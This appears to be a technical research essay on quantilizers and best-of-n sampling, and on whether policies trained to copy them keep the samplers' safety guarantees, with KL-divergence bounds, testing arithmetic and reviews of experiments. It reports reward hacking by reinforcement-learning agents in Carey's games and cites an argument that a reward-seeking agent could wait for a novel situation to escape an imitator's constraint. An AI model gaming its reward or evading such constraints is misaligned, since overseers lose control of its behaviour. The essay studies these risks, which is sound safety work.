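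In the forward part, the policy learns to imitate the better of the two anchor answers. In the backward part, the policy's own answer gets a penalty of ln 16, or 2.77, if it scores worse than both anchor answers, and no penalty otherwise. An answer of median quality loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is 0.69, which is −ln(0.5), the value the exact formula would give. The signal is crude because near the top it barely distinguishes a good answer from one with an abnormally high score, so a separate penalty for moving away from the anchor has to provide the restraint.

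The anchor also moves a small part of the way towards the policy after each step, 2% in some of the main experiments. This compounds the selection, because the best of two answers that are each already the best of two is the best of four. If every copy were exact, ten rounds of best-of-2 would produce a best-of-1,024 policy, although training never draws more than two anchor answers at a time. The cap on the density ratio would double with every round. Developers don't have to choose n in advance, and the policy keeps moving away from the base model until they stop training.

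Google DeepMind applied BOND to Gemma 1.1, a family of small open-weight models, and to two related families, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Google's March 2025 report on Gemma 3 also lists an improved version of BOND among the training methods.

Fine-tuning on winners discards all the other answers. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use the worst answer in each batch as well as the best. They show that, on average, exact best-of-n raises the log of the ratio between the best answer's probability and the worst one's by

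(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8, this target is about 18 nats, which would make the best answer roughly 76 million times more likely relative to the worst. The loss penalizes the model for going above or below the target.

A model can reach the target by making both the best and worst answers less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. The lost probability then moves to answers that the training loss doesn't cover, which in the experiments tended to be very long ones. Gui and colleagues fixed this by adding ordinary fine-tuning on the best answers, which keeps them probable, and called the combined method BoNBoN.

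Fine-tuning on winners did poorly on its own in these studies. Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement, and Amini and colleagues could not get a good trade-off between reward and KL divergence with it. These results are not a fair test of Meta's method. Both studies fine-tuned small models, Pythia-2.8b and GPT-2, on winners drawn from a fixed starting model. Meta ran several rounds, with fresh human comparisons, on a model 25 times the size of Pythia-2.8b.

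### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 with an unusually full account of its training. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its V3 base model on a few thousand long worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. In the next stage, rejection sampling, it drew several solutions to each problem from the reinforcement-trained model and kept only the correct ones. In some cases it used V3 to check solutions against a reference answer. It also discarded solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read.

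This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, partly from V3's fine-tuning data. It then went back to the V3 base model, fine-tuned it on all 800,000 examples for two epochs, and ran another stage of reinforcement learning.

Keeping every correct solution is closer to quantilizing than to best-of-n. If the sampled model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a model trained to match the distribution of filtered answers exactly is four times as likely to produce each correct solution, as a 0.25-quantilizer would be. But the equivalent q is smaller for harder problems. Where the sampled model succeeds once in a thousand tries, each correct solution becomes a thousand times as likely, and so does any flawed solution that the checker accepted.

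The reinforcement learning stages also draw a group of answers to each question, using an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For R1-Zero, an experimental version that skipped the initial fine-tuning, DeepSeek drew 16 answers to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

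DeepSeek used groups to save computation in training. PPO normally uses a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO uses the group average instead. DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

Like Meta, DeepSeek passed the selected answers on to smaller models. It fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 800,000 examples, without further reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47%.

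Other developers followed similar routes in 2025. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models to handle both long reasoning and quick replies, partly on answers it had sampled from an earlier stage of the same model and filtered. For its smaller models, it skipped most of the training pipeline and trained them to match the word-by-word probabilities of a larger Qwen3 model. To build V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used them to generate training data for a single general model.

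Moonshot AI used several methods to shorten the reasoning of its Kimi k1.5 model. In one, it selected for length by drawing eight answers to each question and fine-tuning the model on the shortest correct one.

### Whether inference cost is the reason

Developers give quite different reasons for all this training. The table sets out what they have written about each step.

| System | Training step | Reason given |
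|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | "some benefit when inference-time compute is more limited" |
| LaMDA, Google | Fine-tuning on filtered dialogue | No reason beyond the gains in safety and quality |
| Llama 2-Chat, Meta | Fine-tuning on winners | The best answer scores well above the median; small models gain the large model's abilities |
| Variational best-of-N, Amini and colleagues | Backward KL | Best-of-n has "significant computational overhead during inference" |
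| BoNBoN, Gui and colleagues | Best and worst of n | Best-of-n "requires drawing n samples for each inference" |
| BOND, Sessa and colleagues | Both directions of KL | To match best-of-n "without its significant computational overhead at inference time" |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning on correct answers | Wider skills, such as writing, and more readable reasoning |
| Small versions of R1 | Fine-tuning on R1's examples | Reasoning ability in more efficient models |
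| Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI | Fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer | Good answers with fewer tokens |
| Small Qwen3 models, Alibaba | Matching a larger model | Less computation and development work in training |

The stated purpose of all three methods built to copy best-of-n is to reduce inference cost. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning in the same terms, as "paying the cost of inference during training rather than for every input". These statements are good evidence about why researchers distill best-of-n, but weaker evidence about commercial training in general, since a paper on copying a sampler is bound to start from the sampler's drawbacks. Of the three methods, only BOND has a clear record of use in released models.

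Meta wanted each round of Llama 2's training to produce a better model and a better starting point for the next round, and its account doesn't present the procedure as a way to avoid sampling at deployment. But these gains are hard to separate from inference cost. If the model learned to reproduce the results of each round perfectly, four rounds of best-of-16 would amount to best-of-65,536. Nobody would draw 65,536 answers to a user's question, so training in rounds gives developers much stronger selection than they could practically use at deployment.

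Developers train smaller models on a large model's answers partly for a reason other than avoiding the compute of drawing n samples. Best-of-n on a small model can only select from what that model writes, and no practical number of samples will make it reliably produce the solutions of a model ten times its size. Training on the large model's answers can change what the small model writes. The small model also takes less compute to run than the large one, but this saving comes from its size, not from eliminating the factor of n.

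Inference cost explains even less of why developers train selection into reasoning models, because the selector often isn't available at deployment. DeepSeek could discard wrong solutions because it had the right answers to its training problems. A user who asks a new question doesn't supply the answer, so DeepSeek couldn't run the same selection even if computation were free. It would have to use a vote among the answers or a learned reward model, with the weaknesses that led DeepSeek to avoid one for R1-Zero. Programming is a partial exception, since a user's project may come with tests.

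We can weigh cost against developers' other motives by asking what they would do if inference were free. WebGPT's developers would fairly clearly have had little reason to train with reinforcement learning, because the reward model was available at deployment and reinforcement learning added almost nothing to best-of-64. For R1-Zero, reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 71%, and a majority vote over 64 answers from the trained model raised it to 86.7%, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to do both. Its sampler would then draw from the trained model, and the developers would have to judge that model safe before they could use it as the base distribution of a quantilizer.

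## What the safety guarantee loses when a trained policy replaces the sampler

Carey states the assumptions of the theorem behind the 1/q bound more fully than the simple version, which assumes that harm is non-negative. He splits the true value of an action into the proxy score U(a), which the designers wrote down, and a hidden part I(a), which they left out. In the building manager's case, U is the projected savings, and I is −100 for the plan that shuts off the fire alarms and zero for the other plans.

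Taylor's guarantee, as Carey restates it, needs two things to be true of the hidden part:

- E_P[I] ≥ −k. On average, actions drawn from the base distribution do at most k units of hidden harm. The thought is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but will then get it right when demonstrating the task.
- I(a) ≤ c for every action. The proxy never understates an action's value by more than c.

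The expected true value of a q-quantilizer is then at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The proof takes two lines. Because c − I(a) is never negative and Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q,

E_Q[c − I] ≤ E_P[c − I]/q ≤ (c + k)/q,

so E_Q[I] ≥ c − (c + k)/q = −k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

If the proxy never understates anything, c is zero and the hidden harm is at most k/q. For the building manager, k = 0.1 and q = 0.2, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the harm the quantilizer did in that example.

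The constant c makes a large difference. If the proxy could understate a plan by 10 units, the floor on hidden value would drop from −0.5 to −40.5, because hidden benefits in the base distribution can offset hidden harms in the average. The hidden value of the manager's usual plans might average near zero because most of them keep the tenants comfortable, which nobody measures, while a few do serious damage. Selecting on savings could keep the damaging plans and drop the others.

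Carey shows that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of P has any guarantee. If the harms are limited and the benefits are not, either imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than quantilizing. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where the main danger is harm that nobody thought to penalize. Chatbots fit this description fairly well, because the reward model rarely underrates an answer by much but can greatly overrate a harmful one.

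### Why the largest ratio decides

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee. Let S be any strategy that chooses only among actions P sometimes takes, and let 1/q be the largest value of S(a)/P(a), reached at action a*. Suppose c is zero, a* does hidden harm of k/P(a*), and every other action does none. The average harm under P is then k, so the assumption holds. The average harm under S is k·S(a*)/P(a*), which equals k/q.

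The worst case for S is therefore at least as bad as the quantilizer's. The quantilizer also gets the highest proxy score of any strategy with that cap, because it makes the highest-scoring actions 1/q times as likely as they are under the base distribution and never takes the rest.

A trained policy's guarantee thus depends on its largest ratio. Suppose a policy matches a 0.1-quantilizer almost everywhere but makes one obscure answer 50,000 times as likely as under P. Its worst-case harm is 50,000k, compared with 10k for the quantilizer.

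Carey's Theorem 6b covers the extreme case, in which S gives some probability to an action that P never takes. The expected harm of S then has no upper limit, because the first assumption only limits harm from actions that P takes. Carey applies this to methods that pick the one action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to the demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, any single action has probability zero under P, so these methods have no guarantee.

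A language model's full distribution gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. The theorem does apply if the developers define P with a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens, as many systems do, and the trained policy produces a text that the rule would have excluded. Otherwise the ratio is finite but can be extremely large. An answer with probability 10^−30 under P and 10^−3 under the trained policy has a ratio of 10^27, which is no better in practice than having no bound.

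### A close copy can still break the cap

Suppose catastrophic answers have a combined probability of one in a million under P. A 0.1-quantilizer gives such an answer with probability at most one in 100,000. A developer trains a policy π to copy the quantilizer Q and gets the KL divergence between them down to 0.01 nats. This is a very close copy, because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer and so averages only 0.00001 nats per token for answers of 1,000 tokens.

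To find out how often π can cause a catastrophe, sort all answers into two groups, catastrophic and harmless. Merging outcomes in this way can never increase a KL divergence. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it to work out how far training must move a model before it can solve problems that it rarely gets right. Write a for the probability of catastrophe under Q and x for its probability under π. If KL(Q‖π) is 0.01, then

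a ln(a/x) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − x)) ≤ 0.01.

Fine-tuning on selected answers minimizes the forward divergence. With a = 0.00001, its first term is negligible and its second is almost exactly −ln(1 − x), so x can be as large as 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%.

For the other direction, KL(π‖Q), the condition is

x ln(x/a) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − a)) ≤ 0.01.

When x is small, the left side is close to x ln(x/a) − x. At x = 0.00226 the logarithm is 5.42, so the left side is about 0.01225 − 0.00226 = 0.00999. So π can cause a catastrophe about 0.23% of the time.

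The policy can reach both limits by keeping Q's proportions within each group and shifting weight from the harmless group to the catastrophic one. At 1%, catastrophes are 1,000 times as frequent as the quantilizer's cap allows and 10,000 times as frequent as under P.

Making catastrophes rarer under Q helps surprisingly little. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) considers an action with a small probability δ under the original policy and examines the highest probability it can have under a new policy π with a fixed divergence budget. As δ falls, this maximum shrinks only like 1/ln(1/δ) if the budget limits the KL divergence of π from the original. It shrinks like √δ if the budget limits the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the squared difference between the density ratio and one. The table applies the same reasoning to copies of Q.

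| Limit on the copying error | Possible rate if Q's rate is 1 in 100,000 | Possible rate if Q's rate is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖π) of 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| KL(π‖Q) of 0.01 | 0.23% | 0.08% |
| χ²(π‖Q) of 0.01 | 0.033% | 0.0003% |
| No answer more than twice as likely as under Q | 0.002% | 0.0000002% |

KL(π‖Q) has one advantage. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) notes that it is finite only if π never does anything that Q never does, which rules out the case in Theorem 6b. The same paper derives a ceiling on density ratios. If the divergence is δ, an outcome of probability p can become at most 1 + √(δ/2)/p times as likely. At 0.01 nats, this ceiling is 1.7 for an outcome that occurs 10% of the time and about 7,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000 times. A small KL divergence therefore keeps common behavior close to the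 original but barely constrains rare behavior.

To guarantee that π at most doubles the quantilizer's cap, a developer would need to keep KL(Q‖π) below about 0.000003 nats per answer. For a 1,000-token answer, that is an average of about three billionths of a nat per token.

In practice, developers more often limit the divergence from P than from Q, by adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, but the same arithmetic applies. Best-of-16 has a divergence from P of at most 1.84 nats, and it can raise a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to at most 0.0016%. A trained policy with the same divergence could raise it to about 17%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the general point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a very small, well-targeted change to a policy could substantially alter its behavior within a small KL budget.

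### Whether training error lands on harmful answers

These figures are upper limits for a given copying error, not predictions of what training will do. The 1% figure requires nearly all of the copying error to fall on catastrophic answers. If the error were spread proportionally over all answers, the ratios would stay close to one and the error would do no harm.

Russo gives some grounds for optimism about training that only imitates selected answers. He studies success conditioning, which trains a policy to copy the attempts that passed some test. If the test is "scores in the top fraction q", an exact copy is a q-quantilizer. He proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the rate of passing the test, and that when it fails to improve the policy, it has barely changed it. In his example, a policy picks equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time,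 and one round of success conditioning raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%.

Most of his theory concerns exact copies, but one result covers imperfect ones. For text generation, a copying error of Δ nats can change the success rate by at most √(Δ/2), which is about seven percentage points when Δ is 0.01. This bound is useful for average quality but far too coarse for events that should happen one time in 100,000.

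The success rate also measures only how often attempts pass the test, which may be a poor proxy for good performance. Russo illustrates this with 100 options, one of which reliably earns about 0.9 while the others average 0.5 but vary between very low and very high rewards. Copying only the attempts that score above a fairly high threshold favors the reliable option. Setting the threshold too high favors the volatile options, which sometimes score near the maximum, and average performance falls.

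Reinforcement learning is more likely to concentrate its error, because it keeps moving probability towards whatever scores highest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If large errors become rare quickly enough (light tails), optimal policies under a loosened KL penalty reach high true value. If very large errors are too common (heavy tails), some policies earn unlimited proxy reward but are no better than the base model.

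A KL budget can let a policy gain far more from rare reward-model errors than a capped density ratio would. Suppose the reward model overrates one in a million of P's answers by a million points and one in a billion by a billion points. With a KL budget of 0.01 nats from P, a policy can give the first kind of answer 0.16% of the time, for an average gain of about 1,600 points, or the second kind 0.08% of the time, for a gain of about 800,000. The second kind is a thousand times rarer under P, but the KL budget only halves how often the policy can give it. If the errors were only 14 and 21 points, the gain would be about 0.02 points in either case, so training would do little to favor rare flaws. Capping the density ratio at 10 would limit the gain from either kind to 10 points, even with the million- and billion-point errors.

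Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This is the best evidence here that a KL penalty protects better than the worst case suggests. They add that heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications, so future reward sources might have heavy-tailed errors.

### What testing can establish

A developer can also run the trained policy and count how often it goes wrong, which requires no theory about density ratios. If catastrophes occur at rate r, the chance of seeing none in m independent answers is (1 − r)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, a tester needs this to be 5% or less, so

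m ≥ ln 20/r ≈ 3/r.

Ruling out a 1% catastrophe rate takes only 300 clean answers, so almost any test would expose the worst policy that the KL calculation allows. But certifying that π meets the quantilizer's cap of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean answers, and a single catastrophe during testing raises the requirement to about 474,000 answers. A developer who stops at 30,000 clean answers has only ruled out rates above one in 10,000, which is ten times the cap.

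Generating 300,000 answers takes only about an eighth of the computation that the earlier example used for training, but having people check them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years. An automatic checker is much faster, but if it makes the same mistakes as the reward model, it will pass the answers that the test was supposed to catch.

The quantilizer's cap of one catastrophe in 100,000 answers depends on P causing no more than one in a million, and by the same arithmetic, certifying that takes three million clean answers. For a fixed set of prompts, testing the trained policy directly to the same cap takes a tenth as many samples as certifying the base distribution.

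With the sampler, one assessment of P stays valid even if the developers replace the reward model or change q, because the procedure still caps the density ratio. With a trained policy, they need to test again each time they retrain it.

Tests can also miss rare kinds of prompt. Suppose one request in a million concerns some unusual piece of industrial equipment, and π gives a catastrophic answer every time. A test of 300,000 typical prompts has a 74% chance of containing no such request. π would then pass, and the certified average would be correct. But if a new customer raised the share of these requests to one in a thousand, the overall catastrophe rate would jump to 0.1%. The quantilizer's bound applies to each prompt separately, so on the unusual request the quantilizer causes a catastrophe at most ten times as often as P would. This helps only if P is fairly safe on that request, which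 the developers may not have tested either.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that measuring how similar the test conditions are to deployment doesn't solve the problem. It constructs two loss distributions, one for testing and one for deployment, that differ only by a tiny chance of a very large loss. With a million uses, the distributions can differ by as little as 0.00003 nats, yet the loss that deployment exceeds once in a million uses is at least 10 units higher than the test data imply (about 24 instead of 14). The paper notes that a sufficiently cautious forecast can still be right, so the result doesn't make every forecasting method fail at a given scale.

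### How cost limited optimization

The threshold version of a quantilizer can multiply expected harm by at most 1/q, which is also the average number of draws it needs per answer once the threshold is known. For best-of-n, both numbers are n.

An operator who cares only about money therefore has good reason to keep n small. Going from best-of-16 to best-of-64 quadruples both the bill and the cap on harm, but it raises the highest possible win rate against a single draw only from 94% to 98%, by the formula from Beirami and colleagues. Keeping n small to save money also makes users safer.

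Repeated sampling needs more draws per answer to select more strongly, but a trained policy needs only one draw, however strongly training selected. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-60,000, which moves a model at most about 10 nats in KL divergence, to check a prediction they had fitted on batches of up to 1,000. At one cent per draw, doing this for every query would cost $600 per answer. A policy that reached 10 nats through reinforcement learning would cost no more per query than the model it started from.

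The compute needed to move further from the original policy also grows more slowly with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, divergence in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Going from 2.5 nats to 10 therefore takes about twice as many steps, while best-of-n would have to go from 32 draws to 60,000.

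A KL limit of ten nats also restricts harm much less for a trained policy. Best-of-60,000 sampling can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to 6% at most, but a trained policy within the same limit could raise it to 76%.

Reinforcement learning is usually less extreme than this comparison suggests. Gao and colleagues also found that it uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a policy 10 nats from its starting point has undergone far less selection than best-of-60,000 applies. They conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The amount of human feedback can also limit how far it is worth training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that true performance grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever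 is smaller. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5, so, ignoring constant factors, a developer with that many comparisons gains little by going far beyond 10 nats.

Stopping for this reason requires a way to measure true performance, but an operator who pays for each draw has a reason to keep n small even without one.

### Compounding over rounds

Training in rounds weakens the limit much faster than the number of draws grows. The caps of successive rounds multiply, as in BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, so M exact rounds of best-of-n have a cap of n^M, even if the developers change the reward model between rounds. Those M rounds take only n × M draws per training prompt.

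Sixty draws per prompt give a cap of 60 in a single round, but about 3.5 billion when spread over twenty rounds of best-of-3. After M rounds of best-of-n, the cap is n^M, and once this exceeds 1/P(a), it no longer limits answer a. For a catastrophe with a base probability of one in a million, this happens in the fifth round of best-of-16.

Copying errors weaken the guarantee further, because each round selects from the outputs of the previous copy, including its mistakes. Suppose the reward model always ranks the catastrophic answer first. With exact copies, best-of-16 raises that answer's probability from one in a million to 0.0016% after one round, 0.026% after two, 0.41% after three and 6.3% after four. Now suppose the first copy is slightly wrong and gives the catastrophic answer 1% of the time, which an error of 0.01 nats allows. Even if every later copy is exact, the probability is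 15% after the second round and 92% after the third.

A developer who tested each round would notice this quickly, since 300 answers are enough to expose a 1% failure rate. Meta collected new human comparisons between rounds of Llama 2, which gave it a chance to correct a reward model that had begun to favor bad answers. An error that starts at one in 10,000 would be much harder to spot in the first round and would reach 2.5% two rounds later.

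The risk from explicit sampling can also compound over the steps of a task. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* warns that correlations between separate decisions can multiply the harm. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each with a 1% chance under P, so that it happens once in a million attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each action separately can raise each chance to 10%, making the disaster happen once in a thousand attempts. To keep the original bound, the system has to generate whole attempts at the task and choose among those, which takes a lot of compute for long tasks.

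### How safe the base distribution is

The quantilizer's protection is relative to P, which is usually a trained imitation itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that training a model to imitate trusted people can be expected to make only KL(people‖model) small. By the calculation above, an imitator within 0.01 nats of people who never cause a catastrophe might still cause a catastrophe 1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer built on it could then cause one 10% of the time. They also prove that the policy and the people can both have a tiny KL divergence from the imitator while the policy's divergence from the people is infinite, so staying close to the imitator doesn't imply staying close to the people.

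Their main theorem concerns situations with no precedent in the training data. An ideal Bayesian imitator weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave and favors simple ones. It cannot rule out that people would act strangely in a new situation, so it gives some probability to any behavior with a short description, including "from now on, get as much reward as possible by any means". A reward-seeking agent can wait for something new to happen and then behave that way, with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends on the length of the description. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly.

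Suppose the description takes 20 bits. The imitator then gives the behavior a probability of at least 2^−20, or about one in a million. If the probability is exactly 2^−20, a policy with a budget of 14 nats could adopt the behavior with certainty, while a 0.1-quantilizer drawing from the same imitator would adopt it at most once in 100,000 times. A real description would probably be much longer, so the agent would need a larger budget. But the cap on the density ratio is useful even when P is imperfect, because it limits how much selection can amplify the imperfections.

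Cohen and colleagues would prefer a base policy that asks for help when it is uncertain what people would do. They show that this would solve the problem in theory, but the exact version is intractable, and they had no way to test it.

If the developers have little confidence in P, though, the argument for explicit sampling is weaker. A guarantee of at most ten times an unknown rate may be less useful to them than a careful test of the trained policy they plan to deploy.

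### Whether anyone can train a quantilizer

In the comments on Forethought's essay *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reader brought up Taylor's paper, and one of the essay's writers replied that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Commenters on *explained simply quantilizers* think training one is easy. One describes the threshold procedure, and another says it "really shouldn't be hard" to make a quantilizer now, though he expects it to perform too poorly to be practical.

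Anyone with a language model and a reward model can run a quantilizer by sampling. Fine-tuning on answers drawn from the top fraction q is a training objective whose exact solution is also a quantilizer. But the usual training losses control only averages, and nobody seems to have a training method that ensures the finished model's largest density ratio, over every answer to every prompt, stays below 1/q.

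Developers of language models are still in a better position than Carey was with his game-playing networks, because he had only a sample of human demonstrations and no access to the distribution behind them. A developer who has kept the base model can compute the probability that it and the trained policy each give to any particular answer. Finding the largest ratio between these probabilities among all possible answers is infeasible, but computing the ratio for the one answer the system is about to send takes little more than a single pass through the base model.

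## What experiments show about trained copies of a sampler

The first experiments on quantilizers with human demonstrations used trained copies. Carey collected recordings of people playing three simple games, kept the recordings with the highest proxy scores, and trained neural networks to imitate their moves. This is equivalent to fine-tuning a language model on selected answers. He compared these networks with an imitator trained on all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy score.

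### Carey's three games

In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finish line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it at each step for being far to the right. The reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish line, presumably because finishing would have ended the rewards.

In Hopper, the goal was for a simulated robot to travel far without falling, but the proxy was its average forward lean at the ankle. Leaning correlated with good performance in the human recordings, but the reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over.

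In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score. The true score was the game's score minus a penalty for the share of time the ball spent between the upper-right bumpers. A player can keep the ball bouncing there indefinitely by nudging the table, and the reinforcement learning agent learned to do this.

Carey had 901 recordings for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball, though his totals for the two Hopper players add up to 3,735. The copied quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agent in all three games. In Hopper, the copy with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, but copies with a larger q hardly improved on imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the copies did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but the reinforcement learning agent is the only baseline that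 the copies beat in all three games.

Video Pinball was the only game where the quantilizer's guarantee applied. The penalty can only lower the score, so the proxy never understates how well a player did. Carey expected quantilization to do best there. The disappointing result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a minimum true score but allows a quantilizer to do worse than imitation.

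In Video Pinball, the networks apparently did not learn to play like the high scorers they were imitating. An exact quantilizer's proxy score never falls as q shrinks. The copies' proxy scores rose as q shrank in Mountain Car and Hopper, but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. The game is therefore a poor test of whether a good copy keeps the guarantee.

Carey identifies imperfect copying and the limited sample of recordings as sources of error. The small sample could explain the trouble in Video Pinball, where the top 1% of the recordings is just four games. But the best result in the study came from the top 1% of the Hopper recordings, which is also a small sample. It contains 38 recordings, totaling less than two and a half minutes if the four hours of play that Carey mentions cover the whole Hopper dataset. Video Pinball is also harder to imitate because the network has to learn from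 images of the screen.

These results are all average scores over five training runs. The Video Pinball penalty builds up gradually while the ball is in the wrong place, so it represents a common, mild harm. A network that played well but did something disastrous once in 100,000 games would have looked just as good in these results as one that never did.

### How closely language models match best-of-n

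The language-model experiments below trained models to copy best-of-n or something related to it. None trained a model to copy a quantilizer, and none counted rare, severe outputs.

Sessa and colleagues measured the copying error directly. They trained T5, an older Google language model, to write short summaries, and every 500 steps they estimated the forward and reverse KL divergences between the policy and the best-of-n distribution, for n = 4, 8 and 16. Training on an equal mixture of the two divergences reduced both. Training on the forward divergence alone, which amounts to fine-tuning on best-of-n winners, produced summaries that ranked lower against the base model's than those from the mixture. The paper plots these results but doesn't give final values in the text.

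Such a chart cannot show the rare errors that matter for the guarantee. If best-of-8 gave a catastrophic answer 8 times in a million and the trained policy gave it 100 times in a million, the backward divergence would rise by only about 0.00016 nats.

In a more encouraging experiment, the researchers trained the policy to copy best-of-n of a fixed starting model. Its reward leveled off during training, sooner for smaller n. When they replaced the starting model with the current policy every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising. So a policy with a fixed target does seem to stop near it on average. A developer who wanted to limit selection would keep the target fixed, but Google DeepMind used a moving one for the Gemma models it released.

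Reward doesn't measure how far a policy has moved from the starting model. Two runs on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model differed only in whether the anchor moved a little at every step or jumped every 50 steps. Reward rose at the same rate in both, but one run ended up much further from the starting model in KL divergence.

Gui and colleagues instead measured win rates, or how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. They trained their 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on summarization. On dialogue, the BoNBoN copy of best-of-8 won about 85% of the time, compared with 8/9, or 89%, for exact best-of-8. By this measure, the copy performed like best-of-5 or best-of-6 and kept about nine-tenths of best-of-8's improvement over 50%.

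But models with similar win rates can behave very differently. Gui and colleagues also tested DPO and IPO, which train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO and IPO models with a win rate similar to BoNBoN's nearly doubled the average length of the answers, while BoNBoN changed it little. When asked to list dirty words, the BoNBoN model declined in one short sentence, while the IPO model wrote a paragraph.

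The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these large differences in length. Gui and colleagues point out that KL is very hard to estimate from a limited number of samples when the outputs are long texts, and that training against the estimate may lead the model to exploit the estimate's errors. So a developer who adds a KL penalty may not be controlling the true KL divergence. An estimate that fails to reflect a doubling in length can also fail to reflect a rare bad answer.

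### Training on the answers a model finds most probable

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, tested best-of-n with an unusual score, the log-probability that the model itself assigns to the whole answer. They call any process that shifts a model towards answers it already rates highly "sharpening". Sharpening could help because a model may be better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. Finding the most probable text is computationally hard in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given text is easy, so a system can draw many answers and return the most probable of them.

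They first did this at answer time, with seven models and six sets of questions in mathematics, science and logic, using up to 50 samples. It beat a single ordinary sample for every model on every task, and often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. The gains usually leveled off after 10 or 20 samples.

They then fine-tuned two models on the best-of-50 answers. The table gives the gain in accuracy over the original model with greedy decoding, averaged over three training runs.

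| Model | Task | Lift in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH (harder mathematics) | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8k (elementary school mathematics) | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logical reasoning) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

With a single random draw, the trained models did better than the original model did with greedy decoding. This is good evidence that training can give a model at least part of the benefit of repeated sampling. It doesn't show how large that part is, because the table compares the trained models with greedy decoding and not with best-of-50.

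The figures are also more favorable than typical results would be, because Huang and colleagues chose these four combinations for how well best-of-n had worked on them, tried several training settings, and reported the best point in each training run. Mistral-7B got substantially worse at first and spent about 90% of its training steps recovering, so a developer who stopped early would have ended up with a worse model than the original. Huang and colleagues suspect that better training settings would fix this.

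Gui and colleagues used a different model and different tasks, and got only a marginal improvement from plain fine-tuning on best-of-8 samples. Stronger selection in the training data probably doesn't explain much of the difference in results, because accuracy rose only modestly with n when Huang and colleagues trained Phi3.5-Mini on best-of-10, best-of-25 and best-of-50 answers to MATH questions.

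Huang and colleagues' theoretical results bear more directly on safety. Fine-tuning a model on its best sampled answers requires more samples when the base model is less likely to give the best answer. If the model gives that answer once in a million times, the developer needs something like a million samples to find it. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement under certain assumptions, and they present this as an advantage.

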